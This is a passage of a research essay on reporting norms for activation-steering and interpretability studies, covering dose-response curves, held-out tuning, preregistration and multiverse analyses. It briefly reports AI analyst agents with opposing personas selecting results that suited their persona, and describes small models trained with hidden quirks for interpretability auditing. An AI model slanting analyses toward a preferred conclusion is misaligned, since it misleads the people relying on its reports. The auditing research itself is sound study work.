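Missing details can make a replication fail even when the original result is sound. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), AI replications reproduced the main estimate in 15 of 18 papers with the original authors' materials and in 113 of 287 without them. Some of that gap may be because careful authors are more likely to share their materials.

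Computing power is limited as well. The full search for function vectors, over 36 models and 11 tasks, would cover about 811,000 settings if every model had 32 layers, so it isn't suspicious that earlier papers tested only a few models. Replications face the same constraint. An early version of Jacopin's study had 20 lines per condition, too few to distinguish a near-zero rate of new rhymes from anything below 40%. Jacopin ran the larger experiment after a reviewer asked for a power calculation.

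The strongest sign of selective reporting would be a result that fails to replicate on its original model when tested with new data by people who know every setting. Most of the replications described here couldn't provide that evidence. Ronge and colleagues and Jacopin had no access to Claude's internals, and the GLM-5 team also used a different model from Anthropic's. Da Silva and colleagues re-tested DoLa on an original model, but they used the same two benchmarks, on which a setting that happened to work well the first time would do so again.

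## What should a paper fix in advance and report?

Six norms would prevent most of the errors described so far. A steering paper can show the whole dose-response curve, state strengths in comparable units, choose settings on separate data, fix the strength in advance, report results for every concept and prompt, and repeat the analysis under every defensible setting. No single norm prevents every error. For example, in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) fixed their predictions before seeing new data and reported that 23 of 29 held and the rest failed, but the strengths they had chosen were too weak for one of their five models. Few papers need all six, because the evidence a paper needs depends on what it claims.

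### Whole curves in comparable units

Reporting the effect across a range of strengths, including zero and both positive and negative values, keeps readers from mistaking the result at one strength for a general property of the vector. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared the same steering in an ordinary chat and in an agent that calls tools over several turns. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio of the agent's effect to the chat effect ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 depending on the strength at which it was measured. In all five combinations of model and behaviour that Pinto scored this way, the agent looked easier to steer than the chat model at one strength and harder at another.

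Pinto instead compares midpoints, the strengths at which steering reaches half its full effect. The rule is to test at least five strengths that span a fourfold range and lie on both sides of the midpoint. Only one of the 25 pairs of curves in Pinto's earlier study met this rule.

A full curve can still mislead if it includes strengths at which the text is incoherent. In one OLMo model, the agent's response rose to almost 100% at a strength of 30 and dropped to zero at 43, where only 1% of answers were coherent. A curve fitted through all the points put the agent's midpoint 20 units above the chat model's, but the measured response crossed one half about 4 units below the chat model's midpoint. Pinto excluded this case, although it would have been the largest positive shift in the study. A paper should therefore report a measure of text quality at every strength on the curve.

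Reporting strength in comparable units, rather than as raw coefficients, keeps longer vectors from looking more efficient than they are. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), the refusal vectors for one model had lengths from 2.8 to 5.9. The push needed to change the model's answer to a typical prompt varied little between vectors, but the raw coefficient ranged from about 0.8 to 2.5, mostly because a longer vector needs a smaller coefficient.

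Dividing by the residual length makes models more comparable, but not fully. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, Pinto's raw midpoints differed by a factor of 479, and the correction reduced this to 22. Pinto had set a limit of 10 in advance. The first five combinations differed by a factor of only 2.7 after correction, but adding the sixth, which used Gemma 3 12B, raised the factor above that limit.

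### Choosing and measuring on different data

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, show why a strength should be tested on examples that were not used to choose it. They steered five models to be more likely to call a tool. In their main results, they chose each strength and measured its effect on the same 600 examples, and all five models moved in the intended direction. When they chose the strength on one half of the examples and measured its effect on the other half, the effect in phi-4, which had been the smallest of the five, did not replicate.

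A held-out test still doesn't check the neighbouring settings, and it can't correct a tuning score that doesn't measure something important, such as the false confessions in *AuditBench*.

### Predictions frozen before the data

With prespecification, researchers also record what they expect to find and what would count as failure. Agarwal and colleagues used it to study a narrow kind of mistake. When a language model works out a determinant or integrates by parts, it sometimes writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does everything after it correctly. One such error led Qwen-2.5-72B to answer 323 instead of 83.

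The researchers looked for a direction that controls the sign. They took the vector that the model's final step uses to score the minus token, subtracted the one for the plus token, adjusted the result for the model's last rescaling, and shrank it to length 1. They then replayed each of the model's own solutions up to the sign and changed the output h of two late layers:

h′ = h − α(h·d̂)d̂

where d̂ is the sign direction. Afterwards the component of h along d̂ is (1 − α) times what it was. If it was 5, a dose of α = 1 makes it 0, α = 2 makes it −5, and α = 3 makes it −10. The dose therefore adapts to each case and needs no separate unit of length.

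Agarwal and colleagues used 1,000 cases to choose the layers and pass marks, and kept 2,253 new cases for the test. For each model, they committed a plan to a version-controlled repository before computing any result on that model's new cases. Each plan contained six predictions, such as where in the network the sign appears and how often steering changes it. Mistral would pass the steering test if a dose of 3 changed at least 20% of wrong signs in determinants and 40% in integration. For Phi-4, they predicted that steering would fail, changing at most 10% of signs.

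They withdrew one of the 30 pass marks before taking any measurements. Of the other 29 predictions, 23 passed. Gemma accounted for four of the six misses, mainly because the layers fixed in the plan turned out not to be the best ones. Mistral narrowly missed a mark on how late it determines the sign in integration problems. In Qwen, a pattern predicted at layers 75 and 78 appeared at layer 79 instead.

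The score of 23 deserves some caution. It includes a steering test for Llama that the researchers added later and label exploratory, so the strict count is 22 of 28. A pass also means little if the threshold is low. The threshold for Gemma was a change in 5% of signs, and 27% changed, so it would have passed with a fifth of the effect. The paper also lists Gemma's frozen layers as 55 and 58 in one appendix and as 58 and 60 in another, so readers have to check the repository to learn which layers the plan fixed.

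The steering results on new cases varied enormously. The table shows how often a dose of 3 turned a minus into a plus, in solutions where the model had made a sign error and had written a minus at the tested position:

| Model | Determinants | Integration by parts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 of 121 (35%) | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 39 of 114 (34%) | 39 of 56 (70%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17 of 41 (41%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |
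| Qwen 2.5 72B | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Phi-4 14B | 5 of 122 (4%) | 3 of 68 (4%) |

The 93% comes from 14 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 69% to 99%. The low rate for Phi-4 is much more certain. Random directions of matched size changed 1 of 923 signs across both batches of data, so general disturbance can't explain the successes.

### Why Phi-4 resisted

Phi-4 determines the sign as late in the network as the other models do, and steering does weaken the wrong sign, but the wrong sign starts with a much larger lead. In Phi-4's determinant errors, the wrong sign's logit was typically 17.8 above the right sign's, compared with about 5.5 to 7.5 in Gemma, Llama and Qwen and at most 3 in Mistral.

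Steering at a dose of 3 left about 58% of that lead, so a lead of 17.8 shrinks to about 10 and the model still writes a minus. In this part of the data, only the two signs with the smallest leads, 3.5 and 3.75, changed.

More layers also contribute in Phi-4, where about fifteen push towards the written sign. The two that the researchers steered supply only 19% of the push from MLPs in determinants and 26% in integration. Even replacing the MLP outputs of all fifteen with averages reduced the lead by only 1.3 logits.

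At a larger dose, α = 12, steering a single layer changed 12 of 57 signs in determinants, and steering another layer changed 29 of 40 in integration. Random directions still had almost no effect. Agarwal and colleagues describe the steering as overpowering the model, because in integration the average push was larger than the lead in every case. They also tried giving each case a dose based on its own response, which changed 5 of 10 determinants and 2 of 6 integrals.

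The 4% result is therefore sound for doses up to 3, but it doesn't show that the direction is inactive in Phi-4. Phi-4 differs from the other models partly in the dose it needs. Fixing a strength in advance prevents researchers from choosing one because it happened to give a favorable result, but they can still fix a poor one. The explanation for Phi-4's resistance came from exploratory work on the first batch of data, outside the frozen plan.

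### What a frozen plan can't guarantee

Preregistration, the practice of filing such a plan before seeing the results, works best when researchers publish their failures. After a formula ranked the first five cases perfectly, Pinto registered its prediction that Gemma 3 12B would need a stronger push as an agent than in chat. The model needed a weaker one, and Pinto reported the formula as refuted. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), 7 of the 14 predictions fixed in advance held, 4 failed and 3 had mixed results. In *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), all three of the first tests failed. That paper also fixed the wording of each possible conclusion in advance, which makes it harder to describe a failure as a partial success.

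Outsiders also need to be able to check when the authors fixed the plan. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) publishes a hash of its plan, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. But the only record of when its authors froze the plan is in their private repository, so readers can verify that the file is the same but not that it came before the results. An independent timestamp would easily fix this. *Readable Is Not Steerable* addresses the related risk of looking at the test data repeatedly. Its code (2026) kept the held-out sets closed until the authors had committed the plan, and opened each set only once.

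A plan can also contain a test that cannot fail. Pinto checked 299 registered decision rules against the analysis code and found that for two of them, the code could not output either registered outcome. Pinto wrote the missing code after seeing the data and says those predictions were not blind. Even a sound plan leaves details open, such as how to treat a garbled answer. *On Decision-Valued Maps and Representational Dependence* (2026) notes that such gaps can change results without deliberate manipulation.

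### Every concept and every prompt

Averages can hide what happens to individual prompts. On determinants, steering Phi-4 cut the wrong sign's lead by an average of 9.0 logits but changed only 4% of signs. Steering Mistral cut the lead by an average of only 1.0 logit but changed 34% of signs. The averages alone would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order.

The choice of prompts matters just as much. Agarwal and colleagues also applied the same push to determinants that Llama had solved correctly. It turned 131 of 138 correct minus signs into pluses and left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged, so the sign direction represents "minus" whether or not minus is right. If they had tested only errors, the direction might have looked like a way to repair mistakes.

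Publishing results for every concept prevents authors from dropping the failures, but they can still start with concepts they expect to work. To prevent this, they need a rule for selecting concepts, such as the random draw Tan and colleagues used for their personality datasets. Reporting the size of each effect, not just a pass or fail, also helps. Wu and colleagues treat effect size as their main measure because their pass rate depends on which settings are in the grid.

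### Every defensible setting

A multiverse analysis repeats a test under every combination of reasonable choices. Researchers often show the results as a specification curve, with the estimates sorted from smallest to largest and the choices behind each one marked below. *IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes between using the whole set of estimates to reach one overall conclusion and using it to find which choices change the answer.

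For steering, knowing which choices change the answer is usually more useful than a figure such as "positive in 90% of settings". That figure depends on how many similar settings the researchers included, as does the flip rate in Mahale's study of circuits.

A multiverse analysis can make a solid result look fragile if it includes bad analyses. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) re-examined three well-known examples from social science and kept only the defensible analyses. One result still looked fragile, another had looked unstable because of indefensible analyses, and the verdict on the third was reversed. A steering study should include strengths that turn the text into nonsense on its dose-response curve, but it shouldn't count them as evidence that a moderate strength is unreliable.

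The grid of analysis choices can be small. For its main analysis, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) combined three choices of benchmarks, three choices of models and two ways of treating unreadable answers, for 18 versions. Pinto tried 56 versions of the midpoint analysis. In every case Pinto accepted, the shift had the same direction in at least 93% of the versions, but its size varied by up to a factor of three depending on the formula used for the curve. These results support a claim about the shift's direction but not its exact size.

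### A worked example

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for reports in a fixed format, detailed enough for an auditor to recompute the statistics. The table below shows how short such a report could be, using invented numbers from an imaginary experiment on steering a model towards formal language.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prediction, publicly timestamped before the test | At +10%, formal answers rise by at least 15 points, and by more than with any control |
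| Unit of strength | Length of the push as a share of the average residual length at layer 16 |
| How the setting was chosen | 3 layers × 4 strengths on 50 requests, not used again |
| Strengths tested on 200 new requests | −20%, −10%, 0, +5%, +10%, +20% |
| Formal answers at those strengths | 9%, 21%, 40%, 49%, 63%, 58% |
| Intact answers at those strengths | 71%, 94%, 97%, 96%, 92%, 38% |
| Effect at +10% | +23 points (95% interval 15 to 31) |
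| Individual requests at +10% | 58 became formal, 12 stopped being formal, 130 did not change |
| Controls at +10% | 10 random directions and 10 unrelated concepts: −5 to +8 points |
| All 12 planned style concepts | Median +9 points, range −2 to +31 |
| 24 defensible versions (3 layers, 2 judges, 4 training sets) | Positive in 22, range −1 to +27 points |
| Departures from the plan | None |

The prediction held, and the controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary push of the same size would have had the same effect. But formality was one of the more responsive styles. The median concept gained only 9 points, so it would be wrong for an abstract to give 23 points as the method's typical effect. The curve also shows that +20% is too strong, because most of the text breaks down at that strength. The share of formal answers alone would not reveal this, since it drops only from 63% to 58%.

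### When one strength is unfair to some models

Comparing models or methods at the same strength can put some of them at a disadvantage. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless hidden quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and matched the models within each family on how often they showed the quirk. Then they tested how easily interpretability tools could reveal it.

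For steering, they took the average difference in activations between each model and its version without the quirk, and added it to the model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. One language model compared the steered and unsteered answers and guessed the quirk, and another scored the guess from 1 to 5. They steered each model at the highest strength that kept its text coherent, so the strength often differed between models in the same family.

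In a small follow-up, the researchers gave every model in a family the same strength. The lowest strength in the family tended to suppress the high scores, and the highest did not raise the low ones, so they kept a separate strength for each model.

We would expect both results from the way Szablewski and colleagues set the strengths. The lowest strength is weaker than most of the models could have tolerated, and the highest is too strong for any model with a lower limit to stay coherent. The test, which they call limited and informal, shows that using one strength for all models can be unfair, but it doesn't show that setting one for each model is fair. A model that stays coherent under a stronger intervention has more chance to reveal its quirk, and they acknowledge that this may explain some of the differences between training methods.

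A better comparison would report results both for pushes of equal relative length and for pushes that leave text quality equal. If the same model or method does better in both, the choice of strength doesn't explain the result. If the ranking changes, the result is a difference in tolerance for strong pushes and is worth reporting as one.

### Room to explore, and the cost of computing

A paper can include both planned and exploratory tests as long as it labels which is which. Strict plans would be harmful if they stopped researchers from following up surprises. For example, nobody could have planned all the tests that led to the account of Phi-4. *Located but Not Releasable* reports its pilot results next to the planned ones, so readers can see what shaped the design. The next study can then test an exploratory finding as a prediction.

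A more serious objection to full sweeps is that they take too much computation. Testing 32 layers at 9 strengths on 200 prompts requires 57,600 answers for one concept. But researchers rarely need the full curve at every layer. They could test 3 promising layers at 9 strengths on 50 prompts (1,350 answers), then measure the whole curve at the best layer on 200 new prompts (1,800 answers). The total is 3,150 answers, about 5% of the full sweep. A measure such as d′ can help them pick the three layers with little extra computation.

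AI agents may also make multiverse analyses easier to run. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents produced more than 6,000 analyses of one survey question about immigration and welfare, of which 4,392 passed a methodological review. However, agents with opposing personas selected results that suited their persona. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) recommends that any analysis by AI come with a specification curve and the exact prompts, since the wording of the prompts can influence the conclusion.

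### Matching the norms to the claim

The matching below is a synthesis of the evidence in these sections, not a standard that any of the cited papers proposes.

| Claim | Evidence the paper needs | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| An effect exists | One setting, fixed in advance or chosen on separate data, with matched controls | Full curve, other concepts |
| The effect is typically this large | Every planned concept and prompt, with strengths chosen by a fixed rule and tested on new data | Results at every layer |
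| One method or model steers better than another | Whole curves in comparable units, equal effort in tuning, and text quality at each strength | A causal explanation of the difference |
| A feature or direction means X | Several strengths and both signs, nearby layers, unrelated concepts as controls, and prompts on which X and its rivals predict different outcomes | An estimate of the typical effect |

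The sign-error study shows why the distinction matters. Steering along the sign direction changed 13 of 14 signs in Llama, while random directions had almost no effect. This is enough to show that the sign direction can control what the model writes. But it doesn't establish the typical effect, since the median across the ten combinations of model and task is about 37%. Whether Llama is easier to steer than Phi-4 depends on the dose, so comparing them also requires results at the higher doses. Only the tests on correct answers could show whether the direction represents "minus" or "mistake".

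To claim that an effect does not exist, researchers need more than the first row of the table lists. They need a curve that extends to the dose at which the text breaks down, and preferably a positive control, meaning a vector known to work in the same model. A team that can test only one setting can still publish a useful null result if it states the dose, as in "no effect at doses up to 3".
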